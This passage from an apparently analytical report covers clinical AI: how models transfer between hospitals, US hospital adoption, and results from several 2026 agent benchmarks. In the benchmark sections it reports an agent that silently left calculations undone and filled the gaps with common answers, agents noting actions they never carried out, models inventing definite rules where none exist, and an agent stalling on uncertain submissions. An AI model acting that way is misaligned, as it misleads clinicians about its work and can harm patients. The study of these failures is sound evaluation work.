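Models that read scans have the same problem. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed six studies that tested a model both on data like its training data and on data from elsewhere. One model detected fractures in CT scans of the neck. In older trauma patients, its sensitivity stayed almost the same (86%, compared with 85% originally), but its specificity fell from 94% to 70%. The reviewers suggest that age-related changes in the spine or differences in scan quality may have caused the extra false alarms.

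If 5% of the people scanned had a fracture, this drop would cut the share of alerts that were correct from 43% to 13%. But the study included only 50 people with a fracture and 50 without, so the drop of 24 percentage points amounts to about 12 people. The reviewers also rated the study at high risk of bias because of how the researchers selected patients.

The other five models lost much less. One that identified cancers that had spread to the bones went from 92.3% accuracy to 91.1%. The median fall in AUROC across the review was about 0.03. Suleman and colleagues conclude that specificity suffers most when a model moves, but that conclusion depends heavily on the neck study. Of the other three studies that reported specificity, one found that it fell by one point and two found that it rose.

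Six studies are too few to show what usually happens. An earlier review of 86 radiology algorithms, which Suleman and colleagues cite, found that 81% were less accurate on outside data and nearly a quarter lost at least 0.10 in AUROC. Losses that large are common enough to worry about, but most of the algorithms lost less.

### Systems that transferred well

Some models have kept nearly all their accuracy on outside data. *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence* (Lobodzinski and Piotrowicz, 2026) describes an algorithm that detects a weakly pumping heart from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. In a test on 13,960 patients at four US health systems, it had an AUROC of 0.92, even though the hospitals used machines from different manufacturers. The paper also cites a review of 40 heart disease studies in which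 AUROC fell by an average of only about two percentage points on outside data. ECG models may transfer well because an ECG measures the heart directly, whereas a sepsis model also depends on which tests staff order and when. However, the AUROC of another ECG model, which detects heart attacks, fell from 0.91 to 0.85 when researchers tested it in Germany.

Systems that read text written by hospital staff can also transfer well. In *Transferable Self-Harm Surveillance from Emergency Department Triage Notes*, Chen, Rajaram and colleagues (2026) built a system to count emergency visits for self-harm in Australia, where diagnostic codes miss many cases. It reads the short note that a nurse writes when a patient arrives. A language model first screens every note, then extracts evidence from those that may describe self-harm, and a simple statistical classifier makes the final decision. The researchers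 trained the classifier on notes from the Royal Melbourne Hospital and used it unchanged at Latrobe Regional Health, which serves a largely rural area, and at Sunshine Hospital, in Melbourne's western suburbs.

| Hospital | Visits involving self-harm | Cases found | Flagged visits that were true cases | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Royal Melbourne | 1.37% | 82% | 84% | 0.985 |
| Latrobe | 1.68% | 84% | 81% | 0.990 |
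| Sunshine | 1.06% | 85% | 71% | 0.985 |

The system worked almost as well at Latrobe as at Royal Melbourne, including on notes from 2018 to 2022. At Sunshine it ranked visits just as well, as measured by AUROC, but more of the visits it flagged were false alarms. Its estimated probabilities were also furthest from the true rates there. Rescaling the probabilities with Royal Melbourne's data helped less at Sunshine than at Latrobe, but rescaling them with each hospital's own data brought them closer to the true rates at all three hospitals.

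The share of flagged visits that were true cases fell from 84% at Royal Melbourne to 71% at Sunshine. Self-harm was rarer at Sunshine, but that explains less than a third of the drop and alone would have lowered the share to about 80%. The share fell further because the system also wrongly flagged more of the other visits, nearly 4 in 1,000 compared with about 2 in 1,000 at Royal Melbourne. Sunshine's notes were more than twice as long as Royal Melbourne's, but so were Latrobe's, so length is unlikely to explain the extra false flags.

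Some of these false alarms may not have been mistakes. One of the researchers reread a sample and found that some of the flagged Sunshine notes described an overdose with suicidal intent, even though the people labelling the data had marked those notes as negative. A classifier trained on Sunshine's own notes was correct for 81% of the visits it flagged but found only 77% of cases. Finding more cases could well be worth the extra false alarms for a system that counts cases across a region, but it might not be for a hospital that sent a psychiatrist to every flagged patient.

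The results are encouraging, but all three hospitals are in one Australian state, and the researchers tested the classifier on past notes. It might perform worse in a country where nurses write triage notes differently.

### When the same infection needs a different antibiotic

An agent could turn a model's false alerts into unnecessary treatment. Suppose an agent drafted an antibiotic order after every sepsis alert without checking anything else. With the thresholds in the table above, 87 of every 100 drafts at Michigan would be for patients who did not develop sepsis, compared with 74 in Oregon. The agent could do better by reading the record first, but it would have the same problem as the model, because the same abnormal results mean different things in different patients.

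Even if the agent were right about the infection, it would still have to choose a drug. Laboratories usually take two or three days to identify the bacteria and test which drugs kill them, and doctors often have to start an antibiotic before the results arrive. Until then, the best choice depends on which drugs the local bacteria are likely to resist.

Trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a combination of two antibiotics, is a standard treatment for simple bladder infections. In 2011 the Infectious Diseases Society of America advised against choosing it without a test result in places where more than 20% of the bacteria that cause these infections resist it. Two women of the same age, with identical symptoms and no allergies, can therefore need different drugs. If 12% of the bacteria resist the drug in one woman's town and 30% do in the other's, then by that guidance it is a reasonable choice for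 the first woman but the wrong one for the second, who should get something else, such as nitrofurantoin. An agent that prescribed trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole to both would be wrong about the second woman, however well it understood bladder infections.

For a patient with sepsis, the wrong drug can be fatal, so doctors accept less risk that the bacteria will resist the drug they choose. At a hospital where many gut bacteria resist ceftriaxone, a common injected antibiotic, they may start a very sick patient on meropenem, which kills many of the resistant strains. Copying this habit at a hospital where such resistance is rare would be a mistake, because heavy use of meropenem encourages resistance to it, and few good drugs are left when it fails.

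Local resistance differs from most of the local rules described earlier because it changes which treatment is right. Two hospitals may use different potassium thresholds because their committees made different choices, and patients may do equally well under both. But if their bacteria differ in resistance, the hospitals need to prescribe different antibiotics even if their doctors agree about everything. A test that marked an agent's prescriptions against one hospital's answers could penalise it for a choice that would be right at another hospital.

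Hospitals usually summarise local resistance in an antibiogram, a table that lists, for each kind of bacterium, the share of samples that each drug would work against. Given the antibiogram, an agent could apply the 20% rule in either town without retraining. But the table may overstate resistance in simple cases, because doctors are more likely to send samples from patients who have complicated infections or whose first treatment failed. A hospital-wide average can also hide much higher resistance in intensive care, and last year's table may be out of date.

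The patient's history can matter more than these averages. If a woman in the first town had a bladder infection two months ago with bacteria that resisted trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, the town's 12% is a poor guide to her risk. The agent would need to find that earlier result before prescribing.

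## Why do some hospitals and specialties automate more than others?

Whether a US hospital uses AI depends heavily on who owns it and whose record software it runs. Much of the evidence comes from a yearly survey by the American Hospital Association. Paige Nong and colleagues analysed the 2023 answers and found that 65% of hospitals used predictive models, and fewer than half of those had checked them for bias, according to the University of Minnesota's summary of their work (McDill, 2025, *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools*).

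*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports the newest results, for 2025. Of 2,203 hospitals, 81% used some form of AI. 77% used generative AI, which produces text, and 69% used predictive AI.

The share of US hospitals using generative AI built into their record system roughly doubled to 61% in 2025. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) had reported 31.5% a year earlier. Comparing that number with a 2025 figure that includes other tools would overstate the growth. The questions about predictive AI also changed, so the 71% reported for 2024 and the 69% for 2025 are not evidence of a decline.

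### Ownership and software matter more than location

The table combines the 2025 results with two analyses of the 2024 survey, one by Everson and colleagues and the other, *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, by Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025). The last column gives the gap that remained after Richwine and colleagues adjusted for the hospitals' other characteristics.

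| Hospitals compared | Predictive AI in the record system, 2024 | Generative AI in the record system, 2024 | Adjusted gap in predictive AI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large and small (400 beds or more, under 100) | 96% and 59% | 42% and 27% | 14 points |
| Members of a group and independents | 86% and 37% | 39% and 16% | 24 points |
| Urban and rural | 81% and 56% | 36% and 25% | None |
| Epic and other record systems | 90% and 50% | 49% and 16% (Oracle) | 21 points |

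The gap between urban and rural hospitals was 25 points in 2024, but location made no difference in the adjusted 2025 results. Rural hospitals tend to be small, independent and on other record systems, which seems to account for most of the gap. Remoteness may still matter a little, because the adjustment separated out "critical access" hospitals, which are very small and usually far from any other hospital. They were 8 points less likely to use predictive AI.

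Hospital groups can spread the cost of a data team over many sites, and their members were 43 percentage points more likely than independent hospitals to have developed their own predictive models. Epic, a records vendor, includes models in software its customers already run. Among hospitals using AI, those with tools from their records vendor reported about 2.5 more uses, out of a possible 16, than those without. We can't tell from a survey whether buying Epic leads a hospital to adopt AI, because ambitious hospitals with money to spend may be more likely to choose Epic, and the adjustment for profit margins would only partly correct for that.

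Competition between hospitals seems to matter less than belonging to a hospital group. *Hospital market concentration and hospital adoption of artificial intelligence and machine learning* found that hospitals in a group scored higher on all five measures of AI use, while local market concentration was associated with only some aspects of generative AI.

### Who tests the tools?

Nong's team found that 61% of hospitals using predictive models had checked most or all of them for accuracy on their own patients, and 44% had checked for bias, according to *Moving beyond the benchmarks*. Chang and colleagues report that these figures had risen to 71% and 57% by 2024. Another 15% of hospitals didn't know whether anyone had checked accuracy, although the survey asked for the person who knew most about the hospital's computing. Hospitals reported all of this themselves, and they could count anything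 from a quick look at last month's alerts to a full study as a check.

Hospitals that built their own models, had high profit margins or belonged to a group were more likely to test AI for accuracy and bias, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*. Critical access and other rural hospitals were less likely to, although small rural hospitals have more need to check whether a tool transfers. Developers mostly build and test tools at large urban hospitals, so patients and procedures at a small rural one are more likely to differ from those the tool was developed for, and nobody there may be measuring how well it works.

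Testing may also slow adoption. Everson and colleagues asked whether hospitals tested their predictive models locally for accuracy and bias, and whether they monitored them after launch. Among hospitals that did only one of these three checks for most of their models, 61% were already using generative AI. Among those that did all three, 40% were using it and another 40% planned to within a year. The more careful hospitals may have been taking longer, which would be reasonable, but the early adopters of generative AI were not, on the whole, the hospitals best prepared to find its mistakes.

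Many health systems also lack a dedicated platform for testing AI tools before launch. A survey by the Center for Connected Medicine and the research firm KLAS found that 93% of health systems had deployed AI (results described in Pennic (2026), *CCM and KLAS Research Report*). Only 44% had a dedicated testing platform, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Most health systems lack dedicated AI testing platforms*. The rest may test in other ways, but an agent that places orders is hard to test safely on live patient records.

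### What agents are doing in hospitals

Hospitals in the 2025 survey used AI mostly to write text or estimate risk. The most common use, at 73% of hospitals, was "ambient documentation", in which software listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's note. Predicting inpatients' risks came next at 70%. Fewer hospitals used AI to help read medical images (55%) or recommend treatments (41%).

In March 2026 Epic announced Agent Factory, which MedCity News' *Epic Is Letting Health Systems Build Their Own Agents* describes as a drag-and-drop platform for building agents inside Epic. Epic also supplies three agents of its own, for clinicians, billing staff and patients. HIT Consultant (2026) reported Epic's statement that more than 85% of its customers were already using its AI, but that figure covers everything from drafted messages to agents.

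Two early users are Advocate Health, one of the largest non-profit hospital groups in the country, and ECU Health, which serves a largely rural part of North Carolina. Epic's *Advocate Health, ECU Health See Early Wins with Agent Factory* (2026) reports that Advocate had autonomous agents working in inpatient pharmacy and preparing charts for infusion patients by the end of July. An undated Forkast report describes Advocate as still preparing to launch them, but it may predate Epic's account. "Autonomous" is a broad word here, since HLTH's *Epic, Advocate Health and ECU Health Demonstrate Early AI Agent Deployments* (2026) describes the work as administrative.

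ECU uses AI summaries of patients' charts at all nine of its hospitals to help case managers plan discharges. Epic credits the summaries with saving about 20 hours of chart review a week. Healthcare IT Leaders' *Epic UGM 2026*, a consultancy's blog post, attributes the same 20 hours to a different agent, which summarises requests to transfer patients, and Forkast attributes them to both. In any case, 20 hours is half of one employee's working week, or a little over two hours per hospital, which may well be worthwhile but is far from automating patient care.

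Agents also contact patients. A speaker quoted by the American Medical Association described one that calls patients about their colonoscopies and said it cut no-shows and cancellations by 40% in 30 days. Without a comparison group, it is hard to know how much of the drop the agent caused.

*Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes a similar assistant at a European university hospital, inside Epic and running on the hospital's own computers. In a one-month pilot, 28 doctors from nine specialties held 482 conversations with it, or about 17 each. Most involved summarising records, finding information or drafting notes. After the hospital opened it to everyone, 1,028 users held 14,910 conversations in five months, or about three each per month. Some users will have joined late, which lowers the average, and the doctors in the pilot were probably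 keener than most, as people who join pilots tend to be.

The clearest limit hospitals have set on AI concerns orders. Richard Zane, chief medical and innovation officer at UCHealth in Colorado, said that AI there may prepare an order but that "a clinician must click 'accept'" (quoted in Awesome Capital's *Kill switches, guardrails* (2026), which reposts a Becker's report). Under that policy, an agent could find a potassium of 3.3, apply the ward's protocol and fill in the order for 40 mEq, but a clinician would have to approve it before the patient received any. Healthcare IT Leaders likewise advises hospitals not to start with diagnosis, medication or triage. Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals hesitant to adopt fully autonomous AI* reports a survey in which 75% of health system leaders relied on human validation, but the survey may have included as few as eight leaders, since every percentage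 reported is a multiple of 12.5.

Hospitals also abandon tools. *8 healthcare AI tools CIOs regret buying* (Bruce, 2026) describes health systems dropping products that patients ignored or that Epic had made redundant. These included a virtual navigator at Baptist Health and cameras at Renown that used AI to detect falls. Epic's position can therefore reduce the use of other companies' AI as well as increase AI use overall. Outside companies can still integrate their products with Epic, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT for Healthcare (Bruce, 2026, *What CIOs need to trust ChatGPT's Epic integration*).

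### Why radiology leads

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a list of the AI-enabled medical devices it has authorised, sorted by the specialty of the panel that led the review. Radiology has made up about three quarters of the list for years, while anaesthesiology accounts for one or two percent. Psychiatry and primary care have no panels of their own, so the neurology panel reviews software for depression, for example.

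The FDA list counts authorised products, even if they are hardly used. It also leaves out a lot of software that hospitals use. The first version of Epic's sepsis model reached hundreds of hospitals without FDA authorisation, and tools that only draft notes generally don't need it. Even so, the gap between radiology and other specialties is too large for these limitations to explain.

Digital data may be necessary for automation, but it clearly isn't enough. One explanation for radiology's lead is that its scans are already digital files in a standard format, usually with a written report that can serve as a label for training. A psychiatrist works mainly from conversation, and until recently a computer could read only the note. Yet anaesthesia still has few products, even though monitors in an operating theatre produce a continuous digital stream of heart rate, blood pressure and oxygen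 levels.

Being able to check software's output on the spot explains automation in radiology better than quick feedback from patients does. If software marks a possible bleed, the radiologist can look at that part of the scan, whereas a biopsy may take weeks to confirm what a scan suggested. Anaesthetists get much faster feedback, because a patient's blood pressure responds within minutes of a dose change. If that speed were what mattered, anaesthesia would be far ahead of radiology in automation. Feedback is also slow in psychiatry and primary care, where an antidepressant takes weeks to work and a doctor who prescribes a statin may never learn whether it prevented a heart attack.

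Radiology has many narrow questions. "Is there a bleed on this scan?" has one input and a short list of possible answers. Primary care questions are mostly broader, since a patient may come in about a cough and turn out to be depressed, but some primary care tasks are narrow, and those have been automated first. In 2018 the FDA authorised a system that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs taken in a primary care clinic, without a specialist reading the image. Groningen's potassium program also succeeded at a narrow task, in a unit full of very complicated patients. These examples suggest that it is better to compare automation by task than by specialty.

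In anaesthesia, the harm an error can do seems to explain much of why Sedasys, a sedation machine from Johnson & Johnson, failed commercially. The machine gave propofol to healthy adults having a colonoscopy and cut the dose if their breathing or oxygen level fell. The inputs were digital, the feedback was fast and the decision was narrow. The FDA approved it in 2013, on condition that someone trained in anaesthesia was immediately available. Johnson & Johnson stopped selling it in 2016 because few hospitals had bought it. Too much propofol can stop a patient's breathing within minutes, which leaves little time for anyone to step in, and keeping an anaesthetist nearby removed much of the saving. Anaesthetists, who stood to lose work, had also opposed the machine, partly on safety grounds. A missed finding on a scan can kill too, but a radiologist usually reads the scan anyway, even when software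 is used.

Payment strongly affects which tools spread, whether or not they work well. In the early 2000s Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, began paying extra for computer-aided detection, software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms. By 2008 radiologists used it for about three quarters of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. In a large study published in 2015, Constance Lehman and colleagues compared mammograms read with and without the software and found no improvement in accuracy.

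Hospital surveys also point to a financial motive. Among hospitals with predictive AI, the share using it for billing rose from 36% to 61% between 2023 and 2024, while the share using it to recommend treatments rose by only two percentage points, to 45%. But payment can't be the main reason for radiology's lead, because most radiology AI products earn no separate fee.

Of the five explanations, narrow tasks and minor consequences of error have the best support, as long as "minor" means that someone can catch the mistake before it reaches the patient. Automation also requires digital data. The evidence is limited, though, because these traits tend to occur together and four specialties are too few to separate their effects.

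### Notes as a test of the explanations

AI note-taking is a useful test of the explanations above because very different specialties can use the same tool. It turns conversation into text, which gives psychiatry the digital input it lacked. The doctor can correct the draft a few minutes after the visit, before anyone acts on it. If the explanations are right, psychiatry and primary care should adopt note-taking readily, even though they have so few authorised devices. This happened at the Permanente Medical Group in California, where doctors in primary care, psychiatry and emergency medicine were among the most enthusiastic early users of an AI scribe introduced in late 2023.

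Enthusiasm for an AI scribe doesn't guarantee that it saves time. At UCLA, Paul Lukac and colleagues randomly assigned 238 outpatient doctors to one of two AI scribes or to neither. Doctors given one product spent about 10% less time writing notes than those without a scribe, while those given the other showed no clear change. So the choice of product may matter as much as the decision to use one. The doctors came from 14 specialties. If they were evenly spread, each group had only about six doctors per specialty, which is far too few to tell which specialty benefits most.

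### PhysicianBench: the same agents across 21 specialties

Adoption reflects money, software contracts and caution, so it is a poor guide to what agents can do. *PhysicianBench*, published in May 2026, measures this more directly. Its 100 tasks come from real electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a specialist read a patient's record and answered a primary care doctor's question. The tasks use real patient records, with identities removed and some values altered. They cover 21 specialties, including psychiatry and primary care but not radiology or anaesthesia.

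Each task requires several kinds of work. In one, a 69-year-old woman whose adrenal glands make too little cortisol writes that she feels worse. The agent has to read her record, judge whether her hormone dose is adequate, order any tests and referrals, and save a management plan. The average task takes 27 tool calls. Eleven doctors reviewed the tasks. Each task has several checkpoints, with 670 across the benchmark, and an agent fails a task if it fails any of that task's checkpoints. Some graders are programs that check the record for the correct medical orders, and others are language models that grade the agent's reasoning and notes against a rubric.

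Twelve models attempted every task three times. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, completing 46.3% of tasks in a single attempt (pass@1) and 28.0% on all three attempts (pass^3). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 came second, at 31.7% and 18.0%. The best open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, scored 18.7% and 6.0%.

GPT-5.5's published scores imply that it completed 28 tasks every time, 34 some of the time and 38 never. The 34 inconsistent tasks would be the most troublesome for a hospital. Testing will reveal the tasks that the model always fails, but if it first fails a task on the third try, the hospital may already be using it for that task.

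Averaged over the twelve models, about half of the failed checkpoints involved clinical reasoning. In the two best models, these failures were mostly omissions, such as a missing dose or monitoring plan. Wrong conclusions were rare, but in the case of the woman with too little cortisol, Claude Opus 4.6 mistook one form of the disease for another and recommended fludrocortisone, which she didn't need and which can cause low potassium. It also wrote that she needed an urgent cardiology referral but never placed the order. The main kind of action failure in both models was writing the right action in the note without carrying it out.

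### Why the specialty scores can't rank specialties

GPT-5.5 scored nearly 60% in endocrinology but 29.2% in nephrology and urology. This gap is weak evidence that agents are better suited to endocrinology, because the groups were small. Judging from the percentages, there were only 13 endocrinology tasks and 8 nephrology and urology tasks, so a single task would change the nephrology and urology score by 12.5 points.

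Repeated attempts at the same task tend to have the same result, so trying 8 tasks three times each gives much less information than trying 24 different tasks once. If each attempt had an independent 46.3% chance of success, GPT-5.5 would have succeeded on all three attempts for about 10% of tasks, but it did so for 28%. Scores vary so much between tasks that two equally hard groups of 13 and 8 tasks would differ by 30 points or more about one time in ten. The eight groups form 28 pairs, so a gap of that size in at least one pair would not be surprising even if all the groups were equally hard.

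Other models also put the specialties in a different order. The task counts below are worked out from the published percentages.

| Specialty group | Tasks | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiology | 6 | 38.9% | 27.8% | 33.3% |
| Endocrinology | 13 | 28.2% | 30.8% | 10.3% |
| Gastroenterology and liver | 14 | 28.6% | 21.4% | 26.2% |
| Immunology and infection | 12 | 22.2% | 27.8% | 27.8% |
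| Psychiatry and neurology | 16 | 18.8% | 22.9% | 25.0% |
| Blood and cancer | 13 | 30.8% | 38.5% | 25.6% |
| Nephrology and urology | 8 | 33.3% | 20.8% | 33.3% |
| Lung and other | 18 | 38.9% | 29.6% | 14.8% |

Endocrinology, where GPT-5.5 did so well, was Claude Sonnet 4.6's worst group. Nephrology and urology was one of Sonnet's two best groups and GPT-5.4's worst. If some specialties were harder for agents in general, the models' results should agree more than this. A safer conclusion is that, overall, the best agent in spring 2026 could reliably complete a little over a quarter of these consultations.

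### HealthAgentBench: strong on records, weak on some scans

All twelve of those models are now out of date. *HealthAgentBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a set of 75 tasks from Microsoft Research, compared six agents, some of them built on models released since PhysicianBench. Claude Opus 5 completed 32.0% of the tasks, and its successor, Opus 5.5, completed 57.3%, the highest score. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completed 34.7%, and GPT-6 Astra completed 50.7%. Given these gains, current agents would probably score higher on PhysicianBench than the twelve older models did.

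The tasks use patients' scans, pathology slides and records. Each agent attempted each task once, and the table gives the best result from any of the six agents.

| Kind of task | Tasks | What counted as success | Best success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer clinical questions from records | 6 | Every answer right | 100% |
| Predict new diagnoses from records | 6 | Match a standard model | 100% |
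| Predict cancer survival | 5 | Beat two standard models | 100% |
| Mark tumour areas on a pathology slide | 10 | Close match to the reference | 90% |
| Choose the slides that contain tumour | 10 | Exactly the right set | 60% |
| Correct a chest X-ray report | 10 | No significant errors left | 60% |
| Find errors planted in records | 8 | Every required group of errors found | 50% |
| Identify abnormalities on a chest CT | 10 | Every label right | 30% |
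| Answer questions about a knee MRI | 10 | All six answers right | 20% |

Agents did best with records and worst with CT and MRI, but not every record task was easier than every image task. They were good at finding tumour on pathology slides and much worse at auditing records. The audit was hard because nobody told the agent what to look for. It had to search more than 800,000 rows for impossible values and contradictions, whereas for the clinical questions it was told where to find the data it needed and given 1,020 worked examples.

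The pass marks also make some results look worse than others. If the MRI questions were independent, an agent that got each one right 76% of the time would get all six right only about 20% of the time. For predictions, an agent only had to match or beat standard models, which also make plenty of mistakes. There were ten or fewer tasks of each kind, so a difference of one or two tasks between agents means very little.

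Opus 5 answered 48 of 51 questions about records correctly when it received them in five separate batches, but only 27 when it received them all at once. It had left 24 calculations undone and filled the gaps with the most common answers from the worked examples. This failure would be particularly hard to notice in a hospital. Opus 5.5 got all 51 right both ways by splitting the work among several copies of itself.

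General-purpose agents did worst at reading CT and MRI scans, even though radiology has by far the most authorised AI products. Most products on the FDA's list are narrow models, each trained on large numbers of labelled scans for one or a few findings, while the agents in HealthAgentBench had to work out how to open and inspect a scan. A radiology department that already uses a dozen AI products has therefore learned little about whether an agent could read its scans. Agents can already answer complicated questions about records in specialties that have hardly any authorised products. This doesn't show whether they can do the same with insurers' and hospitals' administrative rules, which may not be in the record at all.

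## Do AI agents know and follow the rules of the place they work in?

The rules that govern a patient's care are usually outside the patient's record. For example, an insurer's conditions for paying for a drug are in a separate document, and so are the ages at which a government funds a vaccine. An agent must know such a rule from training or look it up, then apply it to the patient. Several tests from 2026 make it possible to examine these steps separately.

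### Australian rules, with and without the text

In *AusClinBench*, Epstein (2026), a general practitioner in Melbourne, tested 28 language models on 142 questions about Australian rules between July and October 2026. Of these questions, 52 cover what doctors may bill to Medicare, Australia's public insurance scheme, 33 cover vaccination and screening, and 24 cover when the government subsidises a medicine. The rest cover warning signs that need urgent attention and doctors' duties to their regulator.

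Each model answered every question twice, first without and then with the clause that decides the answer. In one question, a clinic wants to quote genuine, unpaid Google reviews on its website. The model must say whether this is legal and give the maximum fine for an individual. Australian law bans testimonials in advertising for health services, with a fine of up to A$60,000. Only 12 of the 28 models got both parts right without the clause, while all 28 did with it.

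The 16 wrong answers to this question were recall failures, meaning the model answers correctly once it is given the governing rule. If it still answers incorrectly with the rule, Epstein calls this a reasoning failure.

Without the clauses, accuracy ranged from 51.5% to 92.7%. The table shows nine of the 28 models. A "confident error" is a wrong answer given when the model could have answered "I don't know".

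| Model | Correct | Confident errors | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | 92.7% | 6.6% | 0.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.1% | 12.4% | 1.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.9% | 16.1% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 79.6% | 18.2% | 2.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 78.1% | 20.4% | 1.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.8% | 25.0% | 2.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 61.8% | 23.5% | 14.7% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 54.7% | 24.8% | 20.4% |
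| Llama 4 Maverick | 51.5% | 47.8% | 0.7% |

The scores in this table come from only 142 questions, so small gaps between them mean little. Even the gap between GPT-6 Astra Pro and Claude Fable 5.1 could be due to chance. The two Claude 5.5 models ran through different software from the rest, so their scores are less comparable.

In 791 cases, a model got a question wrong in at least one of the two versions. Of these, 684 (86%) were recall failures, 81 were reasoning failures, and in 26 the model was right without the clause and wrong with it. The last two groups may be mostly noise, because they made up 2.4% and 0.8% of all paired answers, while two identical runs of one model disagreed on 2.8%.

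A few reasoning failures were clearly real. For example, one clause applied "unless there are exceptional circumstances", and 13 of the 28 models answered that there was no exception, even though they had been given that wording.

The second version of the test is easy because it supplies the exact clause Epstein used to write the answer. On 37 questions, the clause states part of the answer word for word. Recall failures still made up 81% of failures on the other questions, so copying can't explain most of the result. But an assistant in a clinic would first have to find the right clause among thousands, which this part of the test doesn't require.

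### When a model should say it doesn't know

The rate of confident errors ranged from 6.6% to 47.8%. This rate matters more than accuracy if someone can handle the questions a model declines. Claude Opus 4.8 got 18 percentage points more questions right than Claude Haiku 5.5, but their rates of confident error were almost the same because Haiku declined a fifth of the questions. A clinic that sent every declined question to a person would have about as many unnoticed mistakes with either model, but that person would have much more work with Haiku. Epstein did not check whether the models declined the right questions.

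The guideline makes no recommendation on five vaccination questions, so the correct answer was to say so. The models instead gave a definite instruction in 115 of 140 answers (82%). Five questions on one subject are too few to compare models, but the overall tendency is strong. An agent that did the same could treat a patient according to a rule that no authority had issued.

### Old rules, foreign rules and invented ones

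Epstein tried to trace 571 wrong answers that ten models gave in July, but could classify only 153. Of those, 66% gave an Australian rule that was no longer in force, 22% gave another country's rule, and 12% gave a value that appears in no known rule. The other 418 might divide quite differently. Still, we would expect a large share of outdated answers from models trained on years of text, most of it older than the latest change.

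One question was about a recently changed vaccine recommendation for Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander adults, who are Indigenous Australians. All 28 models got it wrong, and 25 gave the earlier rule. On a question about ear infections in Indigenous children, eight models gave the antibiotic dose recommended in another country. When given the relevant text, all 28 models were right about the vaccine and 27 were right about the dose. The models don't seem to be generally weak on Indigenous health, since they did no worse on the 20 questions about it than on the others.

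Models averaged 56.0% on drug subsidies, their worst category, and 87.6% on vaccination and screening. Even GPT-6 Astra Pro scored only 79.2% on subsidies. Watson for Oncology had a similar problem with South Korean insurance. In Epstein's experience, Australian doctors get most subsidy details from their prescribing software, so the more likely danger is that an assistant contradicts the software.

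Web search helped a great deal. All ten July models scored higher with it, reaching between 84% and 95%. They improved even on questions that Epstein had designed so that the easiest answer to find online was outdated or from another country. Search can find Australia's national rules because they are published, but it would not find a potassium protocol that exists only on a hospital's internal network.

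### One doctor's answer key

Epstein wrote the answer key alone, and nobody has independently reviewed it. At least one answer was out of date. The question was how long an Aboriginal teenager should take preventive antibiotics after one episode of rheumatic fever that had not damaged the heart. The key's answer, taken from a 2017 article, was ten years or until the age of 21. The Australian guideline changed this in 2020 to five years or until the age of 21, whichever is longer.

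Nineteen of the 28 models gave the current figure, but the test marked them wrong until Epstein corrected the answer key in October. The correction changed each model's score by only 0.7 points, but the error shows that people, including a doctor who was checking for old rules, can also rely on them.

No doctors have taken the test, so we don't know whether 92.7% is better or worse than a general practitioner would do from memory. The questions also concentrate on precise rules that are easy to get wrong, so the error rates are not a forecast for an ordinary day in a clinic. (Epstein proposes using tests like this to set a minimum standard for models in clinical products, which a later section takes up.)

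### Insurance cases with a 1,290-document handbook

AusClinBench tests one rule at a time and gives the model nothing to do except answer. Chen, Metelski and colleagues (2026), in *χ-Bench*, a test from May 2026, gave agents whole cases from American health insurance, with 25 tasks of each of three kinds:

- In prior authorisation, the agent works for a clinic and prepares a request for an insurer to approve a treatment in advance.
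- In utilisation review, it works for the insurer and decides what happens to such a request.
- In care management, it phones a patient, invites them to join a support programme, and writes a care plan.

The agents worked in a simulation of 20 office programs. Their handbook had 1,290 documents, including step-by-step procedures, software instructions and insurers' medical policies.

The best of the 30 combinations of model and agent software tested used Claude Opus 4.6. It completed 28.0% of tasks in a single attempt and 18.7% on all three attempts. GPT-5.5 completed 20.9% and 9.3%, respectively. Seventeen of the 75 tasks were never completed by any combination.

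The tasks were hard but not impossible. One healthcare worker tried 15 and completed 13, and both failures involved interpreting a policy.

Claude Opus 4.6's lead over GPT-5.5 is doubtful because another Claude model graded the parts of each task that needed judgement. When GLM-5.2, from a different developer, regraded the results, Claude Opus 4.6's score fell to 21.8% and GPT-5.5's stayed at 20.9%. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 are both now out of date.

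An insurer's office has a queue of cases, so the researchers also gave two agents all 25 cases of one kind in a single session. GPT-5.5's score on utilisation review fell from 32.0% to 2.7%. In the sessions the researchers inspected, the agents typically had 21 cases open at once and finished few of them. An office using agents like these would do better to hand out cases one at a time.

### Why the handbook helped with one job and not another

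The researchers reran GPT-5.5 with parts of the handbook removed. Without the operations handbook, which sets out procedures for each job, the model's score on utilisation review fell from 32.0% to 17.3%. Removing the library of medical policies barely changed the score. The agent probably needed to know how the insurer handled a case, such as which reviewer should see it next, and it couldn't work that out from medical knowledge.

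On approval requests, GPT-5.5 did slightly better with no handbook at all than with only one of the two parts. According to *χ-Bench*, an agent with one part kept checking and refused to submit when it was uncertain. With neither, it went ahead, and the grader accepted the request. (This compares no handbook with half a handbook, so it is no evidence against supplying the whole thing.)

Eight of the 25 approval tasks should end with a request to the insurer, and the other 17 with the case going back for documents or more evidence. Across all 30 combinations, agents succeeded on 37.8% of attempts at the first group and about 2% at the second. An agent that submits more readily can therefore score higher on the first group and lose almost nothing on the second, because agents already fail nearly all of those attempts. In a real clinic, a premature request could lead to a refusal and a delay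 for the patient.

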